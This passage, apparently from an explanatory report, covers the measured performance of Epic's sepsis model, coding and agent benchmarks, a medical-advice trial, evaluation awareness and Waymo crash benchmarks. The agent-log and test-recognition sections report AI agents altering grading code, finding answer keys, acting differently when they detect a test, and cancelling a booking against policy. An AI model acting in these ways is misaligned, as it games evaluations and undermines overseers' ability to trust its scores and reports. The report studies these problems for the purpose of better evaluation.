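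The choice of patients can therefore change a model's measured performance. In the same study, 68% of encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission. When scored once per encounter, the model had an AUROC of 0.89 overall but only 0.75 among patients whom the emergency department admitted. Including the people who went home raised the AUROC without making the model more useful on the wards.

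Patel and colleagues combined 22 outside studies of Epic's prediction models, covering more than 2.3 million patients. The table shows the five models with more than one study. I² is the share of the variation between results that chance would not explain.

| Model | Pooled AUROC in outside studies | Epic's AUROC | I² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration in hospital | 0.79 | 0.80 | 97.2% |
| Sepsis, version 1 | 0.65 | 0.76 to 0.83 | 99.7% |
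| Unplanned readmission | 0.70 | 0.73 | 93.6% |
| Need for end-of-life care | 0.76 | 0.89 | 96.9% |
| Missed appointments | 0.62 | 0.77 | 98.6% |

Patel and colleagues conclude that the sepsis, readmission and end-of-life models performed worse than Epic reported, because the confidence intervals did not overlap. For readmission the difference is small, and the rounded intervals meet at 0.73. The missed-appointment model fell further short of Epic's figure, but Epic had published no interval for it.

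The I² figures are hard to interpret because chance produces very little variation in studies with tens of thousands of patients, so even modest differences between hospitals push I² close to 100%. The range of results is more informative. The deterioration model had a lower I² than the sepsis model, but its results varied more, from 0.63 to 0.85, compared with 0.54 to 0.72 for the sepsis model.

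Nine of the eleven results behind the pooled 0.65 for sepsis come from the single hospital network, and the other two come from Michigan, with overlapping dates. The pooled figure also leaves out the study that found 0.83 with diagnosis codes. It is good evidence that version 1 often did worse than Epic reported, but a poor estimate of how the model did at a typical American hospital.

For many medical models, including most of those in the review of acute kidney injury, nobody has published even this much. The drops for Epic's models ranged from 0.01 to 0.18, so a hospital that subtracted 0.1, the upper end of the usual drop in that review, would have been badly wrong about several of them.

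### Version 2 at four health systems

Version 2 uses a different type of model, and hospitals can adjust it to their own past records before switching it on. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems after each had adjusted the model and put it into use. To compare the health systems fairly, they found the threshold at each one that caught 60% of sepsis cases, as defined by Sepsis-3.

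| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity (share of patients without sepsis who cause no alarm) | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Version 2 did better at every site than version 1, which had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. The comparison favours version 2 somewhat, because Epic designed it to predict Sepsis-3. Version 2 also seems to depend much less on doctors' actions. When Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, its AUROC fell by 0.01 to 0.03.

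Even so, most alarms were false. Michigan's figures show why. Of 10,000 patients there, 410 develop sepsis and 9,590 do not. With a sensitivity of 0.60, the model raises an alarm for 246 of the 410. With a specificity of 0.83, it also raises one for 17% of the others, which is about 1,630 patients. In general,

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

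For Michigan this gives 246 / (246 + 1,630), or about 13%.

The formula also explains why MetroHealth had the highest AUROC but not the highest share of correct alarms. Only 1.8% of its patients developed sepsis, so even a false alarm rate of 4% produced several false alarms for each true one. If 6.4% had developed it, as in Oregon, the same sensitivity and specificity would have made about half of the alarms correct. But sensitivity and specificity would probably change too, since hospitals with more sepsis tend to have sicker patients, and it is harder to tell which of them have sepsis.

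The 60% figure overstates the share of sepsis cases the model catches. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients whose sepsis began in that period. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. At a threshold of 14, the model therefore catches 60% of the remaining 70%, or about 42% of all cases. At Emory, where only 10% of cases were excluded this way, it catches about 54%. The difference depends partly on how quickly a hospital draws and processes blood, which is unrelated to the model's code.

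A hospital cannot determine the right threshold from another hospital's report, even when both use the same software. If Michigan had used MetroHealth's threshold of 35, it would have caught fewer than 60% of the eligible cases, and MetroHealth would have had more false alarms with Michigan's threshold of 14.

### Counting patients or counting predictions

The AUROCs in the last table count each hospital stay once, but the model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and staff respond to alarms as they arrive. Suppose a patient's score crosses the threshold on Monday and sepsis begins on Thursday. The alarm is correct when results are counted by patient, but if each prediction is counted separately and sepsis must begin within four hours, every alarm on Monday is false.

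At Michigan, counting each prediction separately with a four-hour limit reduced the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.75 and the positive predictive value from 13% to about 2%. Staff would have had to evaluate 69 alarms to find one case of sepsis that began within four hours. With a 12-hour limit, the number was 35 at Michigan and between 21 and 26 at the other sites.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger difference at three hospitals in the Boston area. Version 2 ran in silent mode, without local adjustment, during 31,951 hospitalisations. It had an AUROC of 0.86 and 6 false alarms for every true one when evaluated by patient, but an AUROC of 0.62 and 24 false alarms for every true one when evaluated by prediction.

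They attribute the gap partly to a bias in the usual way of counting by patient. For a patient with sepsis, they took the highest score in the eight hours before onset, so the calculation left out earlier false alarms. For a patient without sepsis, they took the highest score from the whole stay. Those stays had a median length of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis, so there was little time for a false alarm. Tuttle and colleagues got the 0.62 by computing an AUROC for each hour after admission and averaging them, so it is not directly comparable with the 0.84 that Dutta and colleagues found by pooling predictions from a locally trained version.

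Many hospitals mute repeated alarms to spare their staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours after each alarm, the AUROC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance. Patients who later developed sepsis often had an early false alarm, and the muting then silenced the more useful alarm that followed.

The right count depends on what staff do with the score. Counting by patient suits a decision they make once per stay, such as adding someone to a watch list, while counting by prediction suits an alarm that a nurse must answer at the bedside immediately.

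### When alarms change the records

Once staff can see the alarms, the test becomes harder to interpret, because acting on an alarm can change the patient's outcome. Among the 10,000 patients at Michigan, there were 246 correct alarms and 1,630 false ones. If staff had responded to 50 of the correct alarms quickly enough to prevent organ failure, the records would show no sepsis in those cases, and the alarms would count as false. The measured positive predictive value would fall from 13% to about 10%, even though the model had worked as the hospital intended.

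The distortion can also make the model look better than it is. Suppose an alarm leads doctors to order cultures and antibiotics for 50 patients whose organs are failing for reasons other than sepsis. Under Sepsis-3 these patients now count as having sepsis, and the measured value rises to about 16%. The model's ability to recognise sepsis has not changed in either case.

Wong and colleagues acknowledge that the second kind of distortion may have inflated their results, but they give two reasons to think the effect was small: the rate of sepsis at each site stayed about the same after version 2 arrived, and staff had already been receiving alarms from version 1. These reasons are fairly persuasive, but the rate could also have stayed steady because distortions in opposite directions cancelled out.

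A silent test avoids this problem, so the results from Mass General Brigham and the Boston area are valuable. But a hospital that already relies on the alarms may be unwilling to switch them off, as happened at Wong and colleagues' four sites. A silent test also cannot show whether the alarms help anyone.

Evidence on whether the alarms help patients is mixed. A statement by Epic (2021) cites an independent study in which the alarms led to faster antibiotics and better outcomes. Kamran and colleagues cite another study that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics. Dutta and colleagues describe a hospital where the odds of dying from sepsis fell by 44% after version 1's alarms began. However, that study identified sepsis from billing codes, and staff who were more alert to sepsis may have started to record milder cases, which would lower the death rate even if treatment stayed the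 same. A trial that showed staff the alarms for a random half of patients would let researchers measure the model's accuracy in the patients whose alarms were hidden, and the alarms' benefit by comparing the two halves.

### One outside study or a test at every hospital

Van Calster and colleagues argue that no prediction model is ever simply "validated". Patel and colleagues conclude that, in practice, each hospital should run a model silently before using it, pay for a thorough local test and keep monitoring it afterwards. Wong and colleagues also recommend local testing.

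The evidence from Epic's model mostly supports them. A study at one of the network's better hospitals would have found an AUROC of 0.72 and not revealed the 0.54 at another. It is easier to refute a general claim with a single outside study than to establish one. The Michigan result of 0.63 showed that buyers could not count on 0.76 to 0.83, but a result of 0.80 there would not have shown that buyers elsewhere could expect that range.

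Local testing has limits too, especially at small hospitals. The Mass General Brigham study included two critical access hospitals, small hospitals that mostly serve rural areas. In five and a half months, they together had 11,215 encounters and only 31 cases of sepsis by the Adult Sepsis Event definition. The confidence interval for the AUROC ran from 0.82 to 0.94, wider than the range across Wong and colleagues' four health systems. Epic recommends at least 35,000 encounters for adjusting version 2, which would take one such hospital nearly three years to collect. For these hospitals, a large study at similar hospitals may be better evidence than their own records.

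Local adjustment also changes what an outside study tests. Michigan and Emory ran different versions of the model, so the four-site study tested Epic's method for producing local versions. A hospital that uses this method gets a version that nobody has tested, so it needs a temporal validation on its own later patients. It is also uncertain how much the adjustment helps. Wong and colleagues did not test an unadjusted version, and an unadjusted version in the Boston area had an AUROC by patient of 0.86, well within the range they found for adjusted versions.

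Independent researchers can find faults that also affect the developer's own tests, such as the leakage in version 1, and can show a buyer the range of results to expect. But a hospital still needs its own data to set the threshold and predict how many alarms its staff will receive.

Hospitals can repeat part of the local test with little work. If reviewers read the records of 400 randomly chosen patients with alarms, they can measure the positive predictive value to within about 3 percentage points. At Michigan's rate, a hospital would have 400 such patients in about eight days. Finding the cases the model missed takes more work, because only about one in 50 of the patients without an alarm had sepsis. Dutta and colleagues found no decline in performance during their study, but it lasted less than six months, and the changes that made EuroSCORE inaccurate took years. Hospitals can use tests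 for drift in the inputs to help decide when to check the model again.

### What the FDA expects

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. In January 2025 it published draft guidance on devices that use AI. HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices* quotes the draft's central advice on monitoring: "In general, manufacturers should have a postmarket performance monitoring plan". The FDA warns in the draft that performance may change or degrade in real use. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, the FDA also recommends how and when companies should describe their monitoring in applications to sell a device.

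Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the FDA made finishing it a top priority for the next 12 months. FDA guidance does not bind manufacturers, so the draft does not create a general duty to monitor. The agency had already completed separate guidance on predetermined change control plans in December 2024. In such a plan, a manufacturer describes planned changes to its software, and the FDA reviews them along with the device.

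Covington's *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) describes the FDA's September 2025 request for practical ways to measure performance in use and to detect and correct changes. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which produces text or images, and again asked about monitoring after release.

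A useful monitoring plan has to specify how the illness is defined, which patients are included, and whether performance is measured per patient or per prediction. For the same model at the same Boston-area hospitals, the AUROC would have been 0.86 measured per patient and 0.62 measured per prediction.

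## Benchmarks and field trials of language models and agents

A general-purpose language model is harder to check against the world than a sepsis model, which has a known purpose and whose predictions a hospital can later compare with its patient records. The company that releases a language model has no comparable record of outcomes. People use the same model to write software, draft letters and ask about chest pain, and what they type next depends on the model's last reply, so there is no stable population of conversations to sample. Developers rely instead on *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. They also use benchmarks to test *agents*, which are language models that work through a task in many steps by running programs, searching the web or changing files.

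Companies and governments partly base decisions about releasing models on these scores. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that test conditions differ from real use, so benchmarks miss risks that arise in new fields and on new tasks. It adds that scores no longer distinguish models once most are near the maximum, and that models increasingly behave differently when they recognise a test. Studies of programming, medical advice and customer service have measured parts of the gap between tests and real use.

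### Tests that reject correct code

Programming is convenient to benchmark because a computer can check much of the work. SWE-bench, which appeared in 2023, uses problems that programmers had already fixed in twelve open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, and writes its own change. The benchmark then runs two sets of hidden tests, all of which the change must pass. One set failed before the original fix and passed after it, and the other checks that the rest of the program still works.

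In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of these problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of coding ability. In February 2026 the company stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

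In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests accepted only one particular implementation. For example, one task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. Its tests imported a function called "get_annotation", a name the description never mentioned, so a working solution that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description left out. In one of these, the original programmer had fixed three bugs at once and the description covered only one.

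If the 82 faulty problems were impossible and the other 418 were sound, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so scores may have had little room left to rise.

Leaked problems raised scores, because the problems and their solutions are public and models can learn them in training. OpenAI had one model question three others (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash), and each of the three could reproduce details of some problems or fixes from memory. In one case Gemini needed only the problem's ID. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. While working on one, it recalled a parameter that the hidden tests required, which it knew from a project's release notes.

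Both faults are internal, because they make the score a poor measure of ability even on the benchmark's own problems. Since one lowers scores and the other raises them, a reader can't tell whether 80.9% is too low or too high.

OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew that advice too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents under human supervision found 200 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks broken, and engineers in a separate review found 249. The best score had meanwhile risen in eight months from 23.3% to 80.3%, or 587 tasks. Even by the lower count of broken tasks, only 531 were sound, so at least 56 of the passes came from broken tasks. Some of the broken tasks have weak tests that accept incomplete fixes. In others, the model may have guessed or remembered what the tests required.

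### What a project's maintainers would accept

Even a faultless version of SWE-bench Verified would cover a narrow range of work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, points out that the benchmark mainly tests simple bug fixes in a few well-known projects. Passing the tests is also only part of a programmer's job. The maintainers of an open-source project, who decide which changes to merge into the shared code, will turn down a change that works if it is hard to read or ignores the project's conventions.

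For the research organisation METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these changes, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

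The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had merged. They accepted only 68% of these, so maintainers' decisions vary a good deal. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's merge rate by 68%, so a model whose solutions the maintainers would merge for 34% of the problems has an adjusted rate of 50%. The adjusted rates were on average 24 percentage points below the test scores, and the unadjusted rates were 35 points below. Even after the adjustment, the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

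The maintainers rejected some changes because they did not fix the problem or broke other code. This is an internal fault because the tests should have caught it. They rejected others that worked but were badly written, which is an external fault because the maintainers care about style but the tests were never meant to check it. Among the newer Claude models, Claude Opus 4 often produced a working but untidy change where its predecessor had failed the tests, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved the quality of the code.

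The models had one attempt each, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and revises. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of mergeable work, and thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems. The maintainers could not run their usual automatic checks, which made the review less realistic. They also overlooked missing tests, which favoured the models. The 24 points are best understood as the error from treating a test score as a merge rate, for models released up to late 2025.

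### Building the maintainers' standard into a benchmark

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, tried to build a benchmark that scores whether code is fit to merge. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks written by more than 20 maintainers, who spent over 40 hours on each task. The maintainers divided their criteria into "blockers", which would stop a merge, and lesser criteria such as readability. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise it scores the weighted share of the criteria it meets.

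The criteria include more than ordinary tests. One check runs the model's own tests on the old, faulty code, where they should fail. Another limits which files the model may change, and a language model judges qualities such as style.

In one task, every warning that a program printed had to go through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line of a long warning through the function and the remaining lines directly to the error output. The user would see the same text, so a test of the program's output would have passed the code. But the maintainer had made this a blocker, because a later change to where the function sends warnings would separate the first line from the rest.

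The current version, described in Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. It also puts more weight on thoroughness. For example, if a request mentions a bug in one place and the same bug exists in another, the model should fix both. The table shows six of the eight models for which Cognition published scores on both versions.

| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Drop in points |
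|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

The six scores span about 10 points on version 1.1 and about 28 on version 2.0, so the harder version separates the models more clearly.

A solution can clear every blocker and still lose points for style, so the share of solutions that cleared every blocker must be at least 45.5% and is probably higher. The 45.5% score therefore does not measure the share of solutions that maintainers would merge.

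Outsiders cannot easily check the benchmark. Cognition keeps the tasks private so they do not leak into training data, but this also prevents the kind of audit that exposed the faults in SWE-bench Verified. *FrontierCode 1.1*, a page in Epoch AI's benchmark catalogue, rates version 1.1 "Not enough info". Lu and colleagues report an 81% improvement over SWE-Bench Pro, but they apply the figure to wrong solutions that pass in one place and to all grading errors in another.

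FrontierCode also relies on maintainers' judgement, but indirectly. Maintainers wrote the criteria in advance, and software and a language model apply them. The criteria are therefore a new specification that again needs external validation, since the scores might not match what maintainers would decide about a solution they did not expect. Maintainers would have to review a sample of the solutions without seeing the scores, as they did for METR.

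### How well scores predict useful work

The same METR study also provides some of the best evidence in favour of benchmarks. The maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found that the tests had rejected a valid change for only one problem. Failing the tests therefore predicted rejection well, even though passing them predicted acceptance poorly. Newer models also had both higher test scores and higher acceptance rates from the maintainers. The acceptance rate seems to have risen about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than the test scores, but that difference largely disappears when the comparison includes only models that led the field at release.

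The result for failed changes and OpenAI's finding that many of the tests are faulty can both be true, because the two reviews checked different things on different samples. OpenAI's engineers checked whether a test could reject a correct solution, and they looked only at problems that o3 had trouble with. METR's maintainers checked whether the tests had actually rejected a valid solution, in a small sample from three projects.

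Epoch AI has tested usefulness more directly by giving models its own staff's work. Six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both scored 65% on average against the standards Epoch applies to people (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

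The benchmarks gave a fair idea of which models would do well, since GPT-6 Astra was also joint first on Epoch's general index of AI capabilities. Progress on benchmarks has also brought progress on real work. In an earlier and smaller attempt at Epoch, AI failed every task. But the benchmarks did not show whether a model was good enough for the job. In a later round, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of the index, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Robot simulators can likewise rank policies correctly without showing whether any of them is good enough to use.

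Hong, Burnham and Bye suggest three reasons for the gap. Many benchmarks compare AI with earlier systems rather than with people. They also favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models specifically for the benchmark. Eleven tasks at one research group cannot show how large the gap is in other jobs, but any employer could run a similar test on its own work.

### A trial of medical advice

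Most benchmarks test a model by itself rather than in conversation with a person, which is how most people use it. Researchers at Oxford measured the difference in a randomised trial (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*). They randomly assigned 1,298 members of the British public to four groups. Three groups could each consult one language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the control group could use any source they would normally turn to, such as a search engine.

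The participants read descriptions of medical situations from a set of ten and imagined that they were the patient. They had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

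People who used the models did no better than the control group on either measure. Because participants were randomly assigned, this is good evidence that access to these models did not help. The comparison with the models alone suggests that the problem arose in the conversations between users and models. The models working alone received the full description, whereas users often left out important details and did not always accept the model's correct suggestions.

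Neither tests of medical knowledge nor simulated patients, a cheaper substitute for human participants, predicted this result. Simulated patients, like simulated roads, can leave out what causes the failure.

The participants were acting, and people in real pain might describe their symptoms more fully, or panic and describe them worse. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details, so the percentages should not be applied to them. A high exam score would not show whether a newer model is better at this.

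Experts can also gain less from a model than its scores suggest. METR found that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI tools from early 2025, although the best models of the time could solve 40% to 52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified on their own.

### Guidelines for randomised trials

Trials of AI use face problems that are rare in drug trials. A company may update its model during the study. People in the control group may use AI anyway, or get its answers from colleagues who have access. Any of these can hide a real effect or make the groups differ in ways the researchers did not intend.

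*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers 33 guidelines for dealing with such problems, grouped under five principles. Four come from the tradition that Campbell and Stanley began: construct validity, internal validity, external validity and the strength of the statistics. The fifth is that researchers should report enough for others to check and repeat the work.

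Researchers should keep the model version fixed and monitor who actually uses AI. They should assign whole teams rather than individuals to a condition when people work closely together. For a new causal claim, the guidelines set a p-value threshold of 0.005, which means that if AI had no effect, a result at least as extreme as the one observed would occur in fewer than 1 in 200 trials. Researchers should also state which people, tasks and AI system their finding covers.

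Fixing the model version makes it clearer what caused a result, but the company may replace that version before the study appears. The control group in the Oxford trial would be harder to set up today, because search engines now often answer medical questions with text written by AI.

### What the logs of agent runs reveal

A pass-or-fail score omits what an agent did during the task, which may take thousands of steps. The agent's log records its instructions, its actions and how the grader judged the result. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) read hundreds of logs and compared their findings with other evaluators' reports.

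Some scores were too high because agents had looked up the answers to security puzzles in online blogs, found the later, corrected version of a program in its stored history, or altered the code that graded them. Other scores were too low. A scoring bug in one set of tasks understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%, and in some benchmarks, tool-use errors accounted for at least half of the failures.

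Kirgis and colleagues call these threats to internal validity, meaning whether a score reflects an agent's ability. Earlier writers would have called most of this construct validity. For Kirgis and colleagues, external validity is whether the ability carries over to real use. Whether a problem threatens internal or external validity depends on what the benchmark is claimed to measure. Suppose an agent reaches its compute limit before it finishes a task. If the benchmark is supposed to measure what the agent can do at all, the score is wrong. If it is supposed to measure what the agent can do within that limit, the score is right but may not apply to a customer who pays for more compute.

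Their own case study used τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent serves simulated airline customers. Under a strict measure that counts a task as solved only if the agent succeeds in all five attempts, errors and ambiguities in the tasks had led to the abilities of leading agents being understated by nearly 50%. Small faults have a large effect on such a measure. If a badly simulated customer spoiled one attempt in ten, a perfect agent would succeed in all five attempts only 59% of the time. The logs also showed kinds of failure that would probably be catastrophic in real service and were not visible in the score.

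Reading logs takes time, so companies often ask a language model to do it. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, tested this on 2,160 customer-service conversations from a later version of the same benchmark. The benchmark scores a conversation by comparing the final state of the database with the correct one. When a language model judged the same transcript twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2% of conversations.

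The judge was especially poor at noticing forbidden actions. In one conversation, the agent cancelled a booking at the customer's request, although the airline's policy forbade cancelling it, and the judge passed the conversation. In 11 of 120 hand-labelled conversations, the agent changed data against the policy. The judge passed at least 10 of these, and a stronger model passed 6. When the stronger model also received the policy, it caught all 11 but failed most of the correct conversations.

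A simple rule caught all 11 by checking whether the agent had changed the database when the task called for no change. The rule would be harder to apply at a real airline, because the benchmark specifies whether a change is due, while an airline would have to work that out for each customer. Still, the comparison suggests that evaluators should examine the record of what an agent did as well as the conversation.

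Published results seldom contain enough information for outsiders to investigate a surprising score. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 100,000 results and found that 96.5% of combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result.

### Models that recognise tests

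A benchmark with realistic tasks can still produce a misleading score if the model can detect that it is being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that Anthropic reported in March 2026, in which Claude Opus 4.6 was answering questions from BrowseComp, a test of web research. The model detected that the questions were oddly specific, identified the benchmark they came from, and then found and used the answer key, so its score no longer measured only web research.

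A model's output does not always show signs that it has recognised a test. Anthropic also examined a model's internal activity and found such signs in about 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems, 16% of a test involving destructive coding actions, and under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share. Leakage may explain part of the 26%, since a model that has memorised a problem can easily recognise it.

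A model's recognition that it is being tested matters for validation if it changes the model's behaviour, and these percentages don't show that it does. An experiment by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research provides more direct evidence. When the researchers suppressed a model's reasoning about whether it was in a test, its covert misbehaviour increased, and when they introduced such reasoning, the misbehaviour decreased. Because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves, the result indicates that the reasoning affected the behaviour.

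Vishwarupe and colleagues propose measuring the effect with a quantity they call the evaluation differential:

differential = rate in test-like conditions − rate in conditions like real use

In one invented example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs, and its developer accepts rates up to 10%. If the differential between testing and use is −20 points, the model schemes 25% of the time in use, and the developer has approved a model that should have failed.

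An average over tests and real use cannot show whether a model behaves differently in the two settings. Suppose one model behaves well in every test and badly in all real use, while another behaves well half the time in both. If half the sample comes from each setting, both models average 50%. More runs would make the average more precise but wouldn't distinguish the models, so evaluators have to compare each model's behavior across the two settings.

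Evaluators can present the same task twice, once with the usual signs of a benchmark and once as a real user might write it. The comparison is useful even when the model doesn't suspect a test, because phrasing alone can change its behavior. The UK AI Security Institute found a 24-point difference on its scale for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, depending on whether users phrased their message as a question.

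A model's suspicion that it is being tested weakens some conclusions more than others. If the model completes a dangerous task in a test, it can do so under those conditions, whatever it suspected. A claim about how often it will misbehave in use is much weaker if the difference between its behavior in tests and in use is unknown. For some tasks nobody can measure this difference, because the tasks have no everyday version to compare with.

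Data from real use avoid much of the problem, as the figure of under 1% suggests. But real conversations have no reference answers, so someone has to judge how well the model did. If a company uses another language model as the judge, it may get verdicts like those in Im's study, where the judge passed nearly every forbidden change. People can label a random sample instead, which is slower but lets the company measure how often the automatic judge is wrong.

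## Records and incidents from driverless taxis

When a driverless taxi crashes, it is usually clear that something went wrong, whereas conversations with a language model have no reference answers. US regulators require companies to report these crashes, and police records show how often human drivers crash in the same cities. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, leads this business and is the only operator that publishes how far its cars travel without a human driver.

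### Building a human benchmark

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same areas. They worked for Waymo, and their study was peer-reviewed. They sorted crashes into eleven types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer of these crashes with a reported injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

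Such a figure depends on the human benchmark as much as on the cars. According to Waymo's safety website, its researchers start with police-reported crashes and estimated mileage in the counties where the taxis operate. They then keep only the data for passenger vehicles on the types of road being compared, which excludes freeways.

A taxi company reports a crash whenever one of its cars is involved, so its crash rate should be compared with the rate of crashed vehicles among human drivers, not the rate of crashes. In 2022 American police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. If a fleet's cars crashed as often as human drivers' cars, comparing the fleet with the lower figure would make it look about 1.7 times as dangerous.

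Many people never report a crash to the police, so the researchers adjust for a federal estimate that police records miss 32% of injury crashes. This raises the injury crash rate for human drivers by nearly half. The researchers don't make this adjustment for serious injuries or airbag deployments.

The last adjustment is for location. Busy districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones, and taxis drive more in busy districts. The researchers therefore weight each area's human crash rate by how much Waymo drives there, the same reweighting used to correct for covariate shift. Crashes are also more frequent late at night, but the researchers cannot adjust for time of day because the human mileage figures are annual averages.

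Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reported the latest figures in September. They cover driving through June 2026. The table shows crashes in which anyone reported an injury, whoever was at fault.

| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
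| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All areas | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Much of the variation between cities comes from the benchmark. Waymo's rate stays between 0.52 and 0.86, while the human rate ranges from 1.95 to 6.71. If San Francisco had the Los Angeles benchmark, its reduction would be 73% instead of 90%. An error in the benchmark could therefore change a city's percentage a good deal, but only a very large error would reverse the overall result. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

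Waymo also reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious or fatal injury than the benchmark, or about 3 crashes instead of about 58. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. Some recent crashes may be missing because Waymo includes them only after obtaining the police report. Waymo does not compare deaths separately because its cars have not driven far enough, which is consistent with Kalra and Paddock's calculation.

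The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and people in old cars. Waymo defends this choice because it shows how the taxis compare with actual traffic. A study by Waymo and the reinsurance company Swiss Re made a stricter comparison, using insurance claims over 25 million miles. Claims for bodily injury were 92% lower than for human-driven cars in general and 90% lower than for recent models. Nobody has made a similar comparison with sober, attentive drivers, because there are no reliable figures for how far they drive.

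### What outside analyses confirm

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) reports an independent check carried out for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). Car insurers fund the institute entirely, according to *Driving Automation Research Program* (Teoh, 2019).

Waymo's researchers raise the human injury rate to allow for unreported crashes, whereas the IIHS team removed minor crashes from the companies' reports. Companies had to report even a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The IIHS team judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police, and kept 22% of 736 crashes. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars without a human driver.

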